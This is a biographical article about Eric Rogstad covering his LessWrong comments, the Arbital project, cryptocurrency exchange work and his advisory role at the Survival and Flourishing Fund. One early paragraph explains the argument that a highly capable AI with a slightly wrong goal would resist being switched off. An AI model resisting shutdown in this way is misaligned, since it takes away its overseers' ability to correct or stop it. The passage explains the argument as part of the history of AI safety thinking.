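# Eric Rogstad: Arbital, grantmaking and arguments about AI risk

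## Education, first jobs and the rationalist community

Eric Rogstad is an American-educated software engineer who has moved between the technology industry and AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. He worked on Arbital, a website for explanations and structured debate, and then built trading systems for cryptocurrency. He advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which helps wealthy donors choose grants for groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival. He has also argued about AI for more than a decade on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI, under the account name ESRogs. He is not well known outside that circle, but few people have been an engineer, a donor, an adviser on grants and a regular critic in the same small field.

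| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| | BSE in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, Duke University |
| | Engineering work at Microsoft and at Amazon |
| About April 2016 to early 2017 | Arbital |
| | Founding engineer at EverMarkets, which the cryptocurrency company CoinList later bought |
| | Led development of CoinList's exchange and derivatives platform |
| | Adviser to SFF |
| 2026 | Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research (announced in his SFF biography) |

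Most of the left column is empty because the list's main source, a short biography on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website, contains only one year, 2026. The Arbital dates come from Alexei Andreev, who ran the company and published *Arbital postmortem* (2018) after it failed.

Little is public about the years before Arbital. According to the biography, Rogstad "did engineering at Amazon and Microsoft," but no public source seems to give the years, teams or products. The biography lists his work in reverse order, from CoinList through EverMarkets and Arbital to Amazon and Microsoft, so he probably held both jobs before the spring of 2016, though it is unclear which came first. Nothing connects either job with AI, but his interest in the subject is evident in what he read and wrote online.

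### LessWrong, MIRI and effective altruism

LessWrong grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias, whose main writers from November 2006 were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. In March 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from the blog to start LessWrong, according to an article on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He had arranged the posts in "sequences", sets of essays to read in order, on how people reason badly and how they might do better. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to writing fiction, and Scott Alexander, another popular author on the site, started his own blog. LessWrong declined until a new team rebuilt it in 2017, and people often call the rebuilt site LW 2.0. The people and organisations that gathered around LessWrong, many of them in Berkeley, California, are loosely called the "rationalist community".

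AI was part of this from the start, because Yudkowsky had been working on it for longer than he had been blogging. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. When Nate Soares, then its director, announced the summer 2015 fundraiser, he described MIRI's work as research on "technical obstacles to designing beneficial smarter-than-human artificial intelligence" (Soares 2015).

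Yudkowsky and his colleagues worried about this before 2015, when no AI system came close to general human ability. They reasoned roughly that nothing known in physics or biology makes human intelligence a ceiling, so engineers may one day build machines that plan and invent better than people do. Such a machine would choose actions according to whatever goal its designers had managed to give it, and people are bad at writing down everything they care about. A slightly wrong goal would be a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one could pursue it in ways its designers had not imagined. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not achieve its goal while off. If that is right, the designers might not get a second try, so the theoretical work has to come before the machine. The argument depends heavily on the step from being capable to pursuing a goal,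 which many people have disputed, and Rogstad was later among those who examined it.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, grew up alongside the forum and shared many of its members. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's better relations with the movement to Luke Muehlhauser's time as executive director, from 2011 to 2015. The two groups also shared an idea about money, which Yudkowsky explained in his essay *Money* with the example of a lawyer who volunteers at a soup kitchen. Because the lawyer's working hours are worth far more than kitchen shifts, the lawyer should instead work some extra hours at the office and donate the pay. If, to use invented figures, an hour of legal work brings in $200 and an hour of kitchen work costs $20, one donated hour at the office pays for ten in the kitchen. *Things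 I Wish They'd Taught Me When I Was Younger*, a later LessWrong post, used the same example to explain "earning to give", which means taking well-paid work in order to donate the income, and called the reasoning behind it a central insight of effective altruism.

### The first comments by ESRogs

That idea appears in one of the earliest comments from the ESRogs account, which opens with a quoted claim that donated professional hours, or the money earned in them, are "far more effective than volunteering unskilled hours." ESRogs was asking what the phrase "paying-customer priority" meant in the middle of the quoted sentence, and whether "paying" was a verb there. The sentence reads like a one-line summary of Yudkowsky's essay, and it may come from *The Craft and the Community*, a set of such summaries covering his essays on how to build a rationalist movement. The comment is evidence that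 its author was reading this material closely, but not that he agreed with it.

The next line was "I would also like to follow the discussion on decision theory." Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, should choose. People on LessWrong were interested in it partly for its own puzzles and partly because of AI. The standard theories give awkward answers when someone else can predict the agent's choice, and people who can read a computer program's code can predict what it will choose.

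In the next comment, ESRogs checked the arithmetic in a discussion of Girl Scout cookie prices. Another user had written that American inflation was close to 1% a year from 2006 to 2011 and 9.25% over the whole period. ESRogs pointed out that five years at 1% compound to 1.01^5 − 1, or about 5%, "much less than 9.25%", and asked whether he had misunderstood. (A total of 9.25% is nearly 1.8% a year.) Since the inflation figures run to 2011, he cannot have written this comment before then, though the two earlier comments could be somewhat older.

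His first surviving remark about AI risk came soon after. It uses the name SIAI, so it probably dates from before the institute was renamed in 2013. "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had questioned whether the institute's work was worth funding. He had suggested that people equipped with narrow AI, meaning systems good at one kind of task, might make that work unnecessary. Another commenter objected that people with power over the world might still not know what to do with it, and could still make fatal mistakes. ESRogs replied that this missed the point. He took Karnofsky to mean that sufficiently advanced narrow AI might make the safety problem far easier, so there was little reason to spend much on it yet.

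The disagreement he had identified is real. If better tools will do the work with little effort, early work is largely wasted, but if the tools arrive at about the same time as the danger, or if nobody has worked out by then what to ask of them, waiting could be disastrous. ESRogs was correcting a reading of someone else's argument and did not say which side he took. Around the same time he posted a link about Yudkowsky's view of "Oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that would only answer questions.

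His other early comments are mostly minor. He asked an author to spell out the abbreviation WBE (whole brain emulation, or running a copy of a brain on a computer), adding that he was "a regular reader" and had still needed to look it up. When someone claimed that an unusually large share of powerful people are sociopaths, he asked for the reason and guessed that ordinary human biases and the incentives of office would explain most bad decisions. When a newcomer's comment was downvoted, he explained what had probably gone wrong and said he hoped the person would stay. The comments show a habit, which he kept, of asking what a sentence means before arguing with it.

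### Is ESRogs Eric Rogstad?

The ESRogs account almost certainly belongs to Eric Rogstad, although no public page appears to state this outright and each piece of evidence could be a coincidence on its own. MIRI thanks an "Eric S Rogstad" in its list of *Top Contributors*, and the account name combines those two initials with the start of the surname. The account's profile line is "Engineer at CoinList.co. Donor to LW 2.0." The job matches Rogstad's SFF biography, and the donation at least roughly matches the $10,000 credited to Eric Rogstad in LessWrong's table of donors to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that maintains the site.

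LessWrong also has an account in his full name, and its comments read like those of someone on the Arbital team. In one, listed in *All of Eric Rogstad's Comments + Replies*, Rogstad explained a plan to let users edit a claim after others had voted on it, with the old votes greyed out, and noted that "this hasn't been implemented yet." Most likely he wrote these comments on Arbital and they moved to LessWrong later, which would explain the two accounts.

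The writing style is also the same on both accounts. Under his own name, he asked one author whether "Wisconsin" should have been "Ohio" in an example about the cheese trade, and another whether the buyer and the seller had swapped pronouns halfway through. Years later, ESRogs asked a forecaster who had put more than 50% on each item in a list of predictions whether the figure applied to each one separately or to all of them together. Many people on LessWrong write like this, so the similarity adds only a little to the case.

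Rogstad's contributions on the MIRI list total $120,440, which in April 2026 was the seventh-largest figure among the institute's past contributors and the fourth-largest from a named individual. For comparison, the 2015 summer fundraiser that Soares announced raised $631,957 from 263 donors, or about $2,400 each. In an older version of the list, MIRI gave the same total for Rogstad, placed him among people who had given since 2015, and explained that such totals include matching funds, so he may have paid less than $120,440 himself. MIRI now counts as "past" anyone who has given less than $500 in the previous five years, so he made nearly all of his donations before the spring of 2021. Donating on this scale as a well-paid engineer fits the pattern of earning to give, but it is unclear whether he thought of it in those terms.

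### How good the evidence is

No newspaper or magazine seems to have written about Rogstad. Information about him comes from his own words, people he worked with and organisations he supported, and these sources differ a good deal in what they can establish.

The SFF biography is the only source for Rogstad's time at Duke, Microsoft and Amazon. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since a false degree or employer would be easy to expose, but people tend to write or approve such biographies themselves, and this one is generous in calling him a "co-founder" of Arbital. According to Andreev, the project started in January 2015 with himself and Yudkowsky, and Rogstad joined more than a year later. Start-ups sometimes give that title to people who arrive early, so the two accounts may be compatible, but the biography alone would mislead readers about when he joined.

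Andreev's retrospective, *Arbital postmortem*, is far more detailed and much less flattering to everyone involved, including him. He warned that his memory was "not particularly great" and that his dates were fuzzy, but Rogstad, Yudkowsky and their colleague Stephanie Zolayvar all reviewed the text before he published it. Their review makes gross errors unlikely. It also makes the retrospective a shared insiders' account, and on some matters the four may have settled for wording that none of them minded.

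The donor lists are the closest to independent records, because the recipients kept the accounts. But they cover only money, and MIRI names only donors who wish to be recognised. The recipients also have ties to Rogstad. Andreev and Zolayvar are on the same MIRI list, as is Ethan Ashkie, who now runs the company behind SFF's grant rounds. SFF had also given MIRI $3,372,000 by April 2026.

Rogstad's forum comments are the best evidence of what he thinks, since he wrote them at the time, in public, to people who could reply. They need to be read carefully, because he constantly quotes others and often states their arguments more clearly than they did, without endorsing them.

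## Arbital, 2015 to 2017

Arbital is the only one of Rogstad's early jobs with a detailed public record, because Andreev wrote its history and many of the site's pages survive. Yudkowsky proposed the idea to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier software for mapping knowledge, found "a huge graveyard of projects", and turned him down. He changed his mind in January 2015, after failing to think of a better start-up. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016.

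### Was Rogstad a co-founder?

Rogstad's Survival and Flourishing Fund biography calls him a co-founder of Arbital, but he arrived late, and in *Arbital postmortem* Andreev discusses the drawbacks of having been a "single founder". Yudkowsky had the idea for Arbital, but when a reader asked what his official role had been, the reply, apparently Andreev's, was "Advisor."

There is still a case for calling Rogstad a co-founder. He arrived before the company's one known funding round, when it had a private test version that hardly anyone except Yudkowsky used. Within months he was deciding with Andreev and Zolayvar what to build. The title may also have been part of the terms on which he joined, although no public document seems to show those terms or whether he held shares. The two accounts are consistent if "co-founder" means an early partner in the company, but not if it means someone who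 was there at the beginning, because by Andreev's dates Rogstad joined later.

### The five-part plan

By the summer of 2015 Andreev understood Yudkowsky's design as five problems, to solve in roughly this order: explanations, debate, notifications, rating and karma.

Arbital was meant to be a better Wikipedia for explanations. Each page would teach one concept, and the software would arrange pages into a course for each reader. For debate, the site would host blog posts and comments, and gather the discussion of each question in one place. It would notify readers of replies and new articles, and writers of proposed edits. The rating system had to identify good pages and comments even when people tried to cheat, and Andreev thought a good enough solution could replace the review site Yelp. Users would have a karma score that affected what they could do on the site, but it was undecided how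 much a reputation earned in mathematics should count in art.

Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page description of all this. Andreev estimated afterwards that the team had built about 15% of it.

The founders most wanted to explain AI safety. But they reasoned that a site on that subject, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never become a general reference work, and that few outsiders would accept its claims. So they turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics, thinking that readers who came to trust Arbital on topics like logarithms might later trust it on AI.

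Their showpiece was a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. A blogger who had tried the site wrote in *Examples first* (2017) that almost any other topic in mathematics would have been a more prudent choice. That seems right, because Bayes' rule was already closely associated with Yudkowsky, who had written an earlier, well-known guide to it, so the new guide did little to make Arbital look like a reference work for everyone.

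### How requisites worked

One of the biggest features the team built in 2016 chose which pages a reader should see, and in what order. It relied on "requisites", which Arbital defined as its units of knowledge. Any page could be a requisite, and authors marked which requisites their page taught and which it required. For each reader, the site recorded every requisite as "not known", "known" or "wanted". All requisites started as "not known", and updates usually came from the reader's answers to a questionnaire.

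Suppose a reader who knows fractions but not probability wants to learn Bayes' rule. The links between pages in this example are invented, but the procedure follows Arbital's help page for authors.

1. The software checks that the reader does not already know Bayes' rule, and finds a page that teaches it. That page requires conditional probability (the chance of one thing given another) and odds.
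2. The reader knows neither, so the software finds a page for each. The page on conditional probability requires probability, and the page on odds requires fractions.
3. The reader knows fractions, so the software drops that requirement. It finds a page on probability, which also requires only fractions, and the search ends.
4. The software flattens the resulting tree into a list in which every requisite comes before the pages that need it: probability, conditional probability, odds, Bayes' rule.

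Odds could also have come first, since the order of those pages doesn't affect the rest of the list. A second reader who already knew probability would get three pages instead of four. When several pages taught the same thing, the software used a scoring formula to choose one. All else being equal, it chose the page with fewer requirements. If pages required one another in a circle, the software broke the circle at an arbitrary point. Arbital advertised the result as "Google Maps for knowledge".

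The team had too few pages to build good paths from. Andreev recalled them trying to make about 30 pages work "in just the right way". If 30 pages each cover a different concept, the scoring formula has nothing to choose between, and every reader gets the same pages minus the ones they can skip. If they cover ten concepts at three levels of difficulty, the formula has choices, but the chains are short and many readers will lack something that no page teaches. When a path read badly, it must also have been hard to tell whether the algorithm was at fault, an author had left out a requirement, or the right page did not exist yet. The team kept revising the rules and adding special cases, partly because Yudkowsky was never satisfied with the result. Andreev later thought they should have left the feature alone and looked for users.

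The Bayes guide had a denser set of pages and made some testing possible. Many people read and loved it, but Andreev could not tell whether the format had helped or Yudkowsky had simply written it well. The team could have tested this by showing some readers a tailored path and others the same text on one long page, but Andreev mentions no such comparison.

The blogger in *Examples first* disliked the questionnaire most, and compared the branching paths to a Choose Your Own Adventure book "where every adventure is just Bayes's theorem again." The blogger could usually tell whether an explanation was at the right level by looking at it, and preferred the beginners' version, with its concrete examples. The blogger wanted several styles of explanation at each level, which requisites could not provide because they recorded what people knew, not how they liked to learn.

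### Writers, readers and money

At its height the mathematics project had about a dozen regular users who wrote a few pages every week. Andreev remembered between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older Bayes guide.

In his surviving comments from this period, Rogstad was trying to make the site easier to join. He drafted front-page text inviting people to help explain the "universal property", a basic idea in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. He suggested ways to lay out a three-part definition so that readers could find the part they needed. A guide for authors on Arbital described "multi-level intuitive explanations" as what set the site apart. Rogstad commented under it to ask for a link to a page explaining the phrase, and added, "Do we have such a page already?"

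The team held a writing party and ran a chat channel with help from Eric Bruylant, who had worked with the Wikipedia community, but this was not enough. Someone the team had asked for mathematics pages in 2016, apparently the LessWrong user Qiaochu Yuan, explained the problem in the comments on *Arbital postmortem*. On Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, people who answer a question soon get thanks and votes. A contributor to Arbital had to choose a topic, write for an unknown reader, and either depend on other people's pages or write a whole sequence alone. Yuan regretted not explaining this at the time to "Eric", who could be either Rogstad or Bruylant.

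In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky and a few because they knew Andreev. That December, alexei and Eric B (the site accounts of Andreev and presumably Bruylant) wrote in *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016) that the money would pay for at least another year of experiments.

Around the time of the funding round, Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar took over product decisions from Yudkowsky, who until then had specified the features and often how they should work. He was not in the office every day, and the other three could not predict what he would want next, so they were often stuck waiting for him. When they tried things their own way, he frequently overruled them, though "never without a decent reason", Andreev said. After the change, they consulted him only on particular points. The timing was awkward, given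 why most of the investors had invested.

### Putting probabilities on claims

The three soon gave up on building a community around mathematics. After about a month of argument they skipped ahead to the second part of the plan, debate, and aimed it at rationalists. The new design centred on the "claim", a page containing a single proposition. Readers could assign it a probability or mark how much they agreed, and authors could reuse the same claim in several posts, so that anyone could see what readers thought of it.

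Rogstad used the feature himself. For example, he put the chance that Congress would impeach Donald Trump during his first term at 1 in 6. The House did so in 2019, but one forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Rogstad also agreed with the claim that a colony away from Earth would be "about as useful as a warm scarf" against the risk from AI, though he thought it would help against pandemics and nuclear war. He then copied in a Facebook discussion in which Robert Wiblin and Paul Crowley argued that the claim missed the real dispute, which was whether a colony would do more good than shelters on Earth.

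This was a general weakness of the design, since the usefulness of a vote depended on how the claim was worded. When a user seemed uncomfortable with how a claim framed its question, Rogstad asked how often that happened. He thought a "wrong question" button would be enough if it was rare, but if it was common, the site might need a separate kind of page for opening a discussion. He also objected that a probability was the wrong measure for one proposition and offered a version with a scale of agreement.

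The company tried the design in an invitation-only trial called Arbital Labs. Its staff seem to have been unsure how openly to present it as LessWrong's successor. In one text, alexei and Eric B guessed that LessWrong would eventually become an archive and Arbital its official replacement, but a public plan on Arbital described replacing LessWrong as "not an explicit goal". Rogstad, commenting on what must have been a draft of their text, argued that it mixed up LessWrong's old role with the larger one planned for Arbital. He pointed out that LessWrong had never solved the problem of helping newcomers catch up with a long debate.

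### The split in early 2017

In early 2017 Andreev burned out. He apologised to the team and spent a month playing video games. When he came back he no longer believed in the discussion project, because he had concluded that most rationalists wanted better debate online but would not work for it. He wanted to build a better tool for blogging, which people already did. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the discussion project.

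They considered running both projects side by side, but Rogstad and Zolayvar left and Andreev kept the company. Anna Salamon mediated, and Andreev thought the process went "pretty well, all things considered". Salamon was one of Arbital's advisers and had played a large part in its turn towards discussion, the direction now in dispute.

Rogstad does not seem to have published his own account of these events. His review of Andreev's account does not mean he agreed with it, since Andreev wrote at the top that the views were his alone and might not be those of the other three. The review is therefore better evidence for the sequence of events than for Andreev's explanations. In his comments on claims, Rogstad treated the design's problems as things to fix, which fits with his wanting to continue, but he did not give his reasons there.

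He would have had good arguments for continuing with the discussion product. It was only a few months old and still closed to most people, and the company had money left. The team had also slowed itself down because, once Yudkowsky was no longer in charge of the product, all three shared responsibility for it and discussed even small details at length. By Andreev's account, it took them a while to recover. The slow start was therefore weak evidence that nobody wanted the product.

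### Why Arbital failed

Andreev's best-supported explanation is the shortage of writers. Almost everyone the team asked wanted to read intuitive mathematics pages, but hardly anyone wanted to write them. An earlier status post, *What's up with Arbital?*, gives the same reason for the failure of the mathematics project, and Yuan's comment describes the problem from the writers' side.

He also blames himself for building too much before finding users. When he showed people an early version in about April 2015, the response was lukewarm, which he attributed to the difficulty of explaining the whole vision. Several commenters replied that he could have tested demand with little effort by asking people to write before there was any software. I would add that he needed to ask for an actual page, since Yuan told the team in 2016 that he would think about contributing and later said this was partly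 due to mild social pressure to sound enthusiastic.

It is harder to say how much of the failure was due to Yudkowsky's control over the design. Waiting for his decisions clearly slowed the team, but taking the decisions away from him did not produce a successful product either. A reply under *Arbital postmortem*, evidently by Yudkowsky, gives a different explanation: he had designed incentives for writers from the start, but the team ran out of time before building them. He added that he had never predicted that the versions they did build would attract many users, and that he had told them so. Two readers asked how the incentives would have worked, but nobody answered in that thread. If the incentives belonged to the rating and karma stages, the plan was seriously flawed, because the first stage needed writers and the rewards for writing came last. Andreev accepted that Yudkowsky's full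 vision had never been properly tried, but doubted that anyone could do so while the details were in Yudkowsky's head.

The explanation that rationalists would not put work into better debate divided the team, and it matters most for Rogstad. The evidence for it is thin. Andreev based it on conversations, some interviews and a few months of a closed trial, and by the time he wrote he was "pleasantly surprised" by the rebuilt LessWrong, which he counted as some evidence against his view. That does not quite vindicate Rogstad and Zolayvar, because people came back to LessWrong largely to write posts and comments under their own account names, which is closer to the blogging that Andreev favoured than to voting on shared propositions.

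Andreev's alternative, a new version called Arbital 2.0, never had a fair test. He described it as "Tumblr for mathematicians", a social network where each user could run separate channels for separate interests. He emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers and got a good number of enthusiastic replies, but the team had trusted enthusiasm too much before. From about the summer of 2017 he found it very hard to work, probably because he had burned out again, and at the end of the year he gave up.

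### What happened to the pages

When he published the retrospective in January 2018, Andreev was closing the company and planned to hand its software and other intellectual property to MIRI. No separate announcement of the transfer seems to be public, but later events are consistent with it. The old site decayed until people could no longer log in and pages loaded slowly or not at all. LessWrong's staff then worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong. RobertM, a LessWrong developer, announced the import with three colleagues on 20 February 2025. Yudkowsky alone had written roughly a quarter of a million words of the material, mostly about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

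An archived Arbital page confirms that the LessWrong account in Rogstad's full name holds his old Arbital comments. On that page, he proposed changing "has some resistance to Eternal September" to "is resistant to Eternal September". "Eternal September" refers to a community losing its standards when many newcomers arrive. The same comment appears in the LessWrong account, along with a few messages that somebody evidently posted to test the comment system, including "I am a real comment. Don't delete me please!"

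LessWrong restored claims as a working feature, and had once had a nearly identical feature of its own. It imported requisites and reading paths only in a limited, read-only form, so authors cannot build new paths, though readers can still follow the old Bayes guide.

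## Trading software, grant advice and AI safety research, 2017 to 2026

Rogstad left Arbital in early 2017 and went back to ordinary software engineering, this time in cryptocurrency. His next known employer, EverMarkets, started in Palo Alto, California, that year, but it is unclear when he joined. His Survival and Flourishing Fund biography calls him a "founding engineer", which usually means one of the first engineers a start-up hires. Press reports name Jim Bai and Craig Austin as co-founders and do not mention him.

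### EverMarkets and CoinList

EverMarkets wanted to let people who held cryptocurrency bet on ordinary financial markets without selling their coins. It opened its exchange to a limited group at the end of May 2019 and to everyone outside the United States on 1 July, according to *S&P 500 Gains Can Earn You Bitcoin on New Bain Capital-Backed Exchange* (2019). Customers put up bitcoin as security for their trades. FXStreet's *EverMarkets Exchange (EMX)'s derivatives platform opens doors to worldwide traders* (2019) reported that the exchange started with two products, a "perpetual swap" on bitcoin and another on an index of American shares. A perpetual swap is a contract that follows the price of something else and never expires, so a customer could profit from a rise in the American stock market without owning shares.

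EverMarkets also planned to match buyers with sellers in periodic auctions, Markets Media reported. Its software would collect orders for a short time and then match them all at once by price and size, so arriving a few thousandths of a second early would give a trader no advantage. On most exchanges, the earlier of two orders at the same price is filled first, so trading firms pay to keep their computers close to the exchange's. As a founding engineer, Rogstad probably worked on the auction system, but no public account describes his part in it, and the company may have changed the design before it opened.

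CoinList, which later bought EverMarkets, was best known for running the first public sales of new cryptocurrencies. On 30 July 2020 it launched a full exchange, CoinList Pro, so that people could trade their coins where they had bought them, according to The Block's *CoinList launches professional exchange in bid to become one-stop shop* (2020). EverMarkets supplied the trading technology, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Exchange*. CoinList advertised systems with "more than one-and-a-half years of live trading", but EverMarkets had let in its first customers only 14 months before, so CoinList may have been counting earlier tests.

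Neither report mentions a purchase. Rogstad's biography seems to be the only public source for it and gives no date. CoinList may have used the software for a while and then bought the company, or the purchase may have happened by July 2020 without reporters noticing.

At CoinList, Rogstad led development of the exchange and derivatives platform, which the biography describes as "processing billions in trading volume." Volume counts a coin every time someone trades it, so the figure is a poor guide to how much money customers kept there or what CoinList earned. The 2020 launch covered only direct purchases and sales of coins, so the derivatives side probably came later. His ESRogs profile still listed CoinList as his employer in April 2026, but the biography puts that work in the past, so the profile may be out of date.

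### BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

While building exchanges, Rogstad also had roles in two organisations started by Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI and then at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2017 Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that gives free services to university groups studying risks to human survival, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In 2019 BERI gave about $2 million to start SFF. The money had come from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and has been SFF's main donor since.

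Rogstad sat on BERI's board until 2021, when a member named Jess replaced him. By then SFF's website listed two advisers, Critch and Rogstad. That year a BERI insider corrected a writer who had described SFF's advisers as BERI's board. The distinction mattered because BERI was applying to SFF for money. By July 2022 it had received more than $1.6 million that way. The insider had never worked on SFF's evaluations and thought that doing so would be a major conflict of interest.

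The separation was not complete, since Critch was on BERI's board and advised SFF. The writer accepted that the description was out of date, which suggests that it was once accurate and that Rogstad held both posts at the same time. That would not be improper if he stayed out of decisions about BERI, but there is no public record of how he and Critch handled those decisions.

SFF does not seem to have publicly described what its advisers do. Critch held the same title, at one point as a volunteer working about two hours a week. Rogstad's role may have been similar, and if so, he could easily have done it alongside a full-time engineering job.

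### How the S-process divides money

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then decide what to give. Its main method is the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators called Recommenders judge the applications, and donors decide how much money to direct through each Recommender.

Suppose two Recommenders, A and B, each direct $500,000. Both rank charity X first, and X needs $300,000. A's next choice is charity Y and B's is charity Z. In the simplest version, A goes first and gives $300,000 to X and the remaining $200,000 to Y. X then needs nothing more, so B gives the whole $500,000 to Z. The software simulates these grants, so the donor sees the result before committing any money. A donor who thinks B's case for Z is weak can reduce Z's grant by giving B a smaller share and running the simulation again, or can decide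 not to give at all.

Letting A go first is unfair to A, who pays for a charity that both wanted. In a 2021 round, the software dealt with this by having simulated stand-ins for the Recommenders take turns assigning $1,000 at a time. A and B would then each pay $150,000 towards X and have $350,000 left for their second choices.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
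| A and B take turns | $300,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| They take turns, but B hides an interest in X | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

The last row shows how a Recommender could cheat. If B expects A to pay for X, B can rank X low and save $150,000 for Z. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, says this is one reason for the donor to move last. A donor who has read the Recommenders' reasoning can notice that B's low opinion of X is suspicious and direct less money through B.

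For each charity, real Recommenders enter what SFF calls a "marginal utility function" rather than a fixed need. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the charity has received a given amount. In the 2021 version, they set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would stop being useful, and the shape of the curve between the two. If the curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar is v × (1 − g/M), where v is the value of the first dollar, g is what the charity has received so far and M is the most it could use.

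Suppose A values X's first dollar at 10 and thinks X could use up to $300,000. After X has received $150,000, its next dollar is worth 10 × (1 − 150/300) = 5. If A values Y's first dollar at 5, A's money then starts going to Y as well, although X is only half funded. If X had convinced A that it could use $600,000, its next dollar would still be worth 7.5 at that stage and would not fall to 5 until X had received $300,000. A charity can therefore get more money by making a believable case for a bigger budget, even if nobody values its first dollar more highly.

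SFF has since added to the method. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a Main Track alongside tracks on fairness and freedom, and a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, and SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million. For the 2026 main round, SFF had estimated $14 million to $28 million but reported a total of $63.64 million. Much of the increase came from a second donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

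Tallinn and Moskovitz, not Rogstad, supplied those sums, and the Recommenders ranked the charities. Nine of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 agreed to let SFF name them, and three made their names public in the 2021 round. Rogstad is on neither list. But SFF lets Recommenders stay anonymous, and the two lists leave out most of its rounds, including the earliest ones, when SFF was much smaller and an adviser might well have evaluated applications too.

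### The Initiative Committee

Rogstad's part in choosing grants is a little clearer on SFF's Initiative Committee, which looks for people and projects to fund and does not take applications. SFF says the committee's discussions include Tallinn, Critch, Rogstad and two to five anonymous voters, who can approve or reject a grant. The wording is ambiguous, but it most naturally means that the anonymous members vote and Rogstad takes part in the discussion. Tallinn and Critch wrote the committee's priorities, with input from others.

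SFF lists 28 of the committee's grants for 2024, which add up to about $16.6 million, all of it from Tallinn. Two entries, each for $100,000 to Jacob Lagerros, are identical and could be one grant listed twice. The largest grant was $4 million to MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Lightcone received $1.72 million for general support, and the Signal Foundation, which runs the Signal messaging app, received $1 million. Several smaller grants, worth up to $900,000 in total, were for prototypes of "flexible hardware-enabled governors", parts built into AI chips to enforce limits on how people use them.

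In 2024, Rogstad was in a very small group discussing grants worth nearly half as much as the whole 2025 S-process round. He could argue for or against each grant, and few people in AI safety have had that chance with so much money. But SFF does not attribute grants to particular members, so readers cannot tell from the list whether he proposed the MILA grant, opposed it or missed the meeting. The list is also poor evidence of his own priorities, because Tallinn took part in the discussions and the money was Tallinn's.

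### Habryka's criticism of SFF's managers

Habryka made the most detailed public criticism of SFF's management in a 2026 conversation published by Austin Chen of the charity funding platform Manifund. He said he was proud of the S-process but thought SFF had been "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants to allow. He blamed the people in charge, whom he described as a small board of Critch, SFF's chief organiser Ethan Ashkie and "Eric Rockstead", as the transcript gives the name.

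The garbled name is obviously Rogstad's, and the error is a reason to be careful with the rest of the text. Chen warned that an AI had edited the transcript for readability and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant. Habryka stood to gain if donors became unhappy with SFF, because he was planning a competing system and hoped to run its first round, of about $10 million, in August 2026. But publicly criticising the people who run SFF's rounds was also a risk, because Lightcone depends partly on those rounds.

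One of his complaints was that SFF would permanently refuse money to anyone who did anything that "remotely looks like advocating for violence", even telling a joke in which a fictional character advocated it. This is a critic's paraphrase, and the actual rule may be narrower. A fund whose grantees warn that AI could kill everyone has good reason to avoid people who might encourage attacks on AI companies. But if the rule is as broad as he described, opponents could search a grantee's old jokes and fiction for something to report, and people would become afraid to write freely.

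He was more upset about "speculation grants", which a chosen group of people can make before the main round is over. They matter because the S-process runs only once a year. Habryka said SFF had suddenly blocked all such grants to advocacy organisations, after leading about 25 of them to expect the money. He guessed that the delayed grants came to $5 million or $6 million, but allowed for anything from $3 million to $10 million. For comparison, SFF had paid out less than $7 million in speculation grants of every kind by the time it announced the 2025 results.

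SFF continued to fund advocacy, however. In the 2026 main round it recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. The groups mainly lost time, but a delay can be serious for a small organisation with salaries to pay. Habryka did not explain why SFF had blocked the grants. American charities face legal limits on lobbying, so the managers may have wanted lawyers to review the grants first, but that is a guess.

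Habryka also called the application difficult and confusing. He said applicants had to give the same answers in several places and could lose the chance of a grant if they missed a part. Chen, who had recently been through it, agreed, calling it "the most complicated application process I've ever seen," which makes this the best-supported of the complaints. Chen also praised SFF for letting grantees spend their money as they see fit. Both men thought it made no sense for SFF to want every Recommender to read every application, when some could specialise.

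In the same round, SFF recommended about $3.7 million for Lightcone, including matching pledges (money that depends on other people donating too). About $3 million of the total came from Moskovitz. So if the managers resented Habryka's criticism, they did not stop a large grant to his organisation.

SFF's title for Rogstad is "Advisor", but the conversation suggests a larger role. Habryka, who had worked closely with SFF, thought of him as one of three people who "run the thing". If that is right, most of Rogstad's influence is over the rules on who may apply, what they must fill in and which early payments can go ahead. Those rules affect every applicant before any Recommender forms an opinion. But Habryka criticised the three managers together and did not say that Rogstad had made or supported any particular decision.

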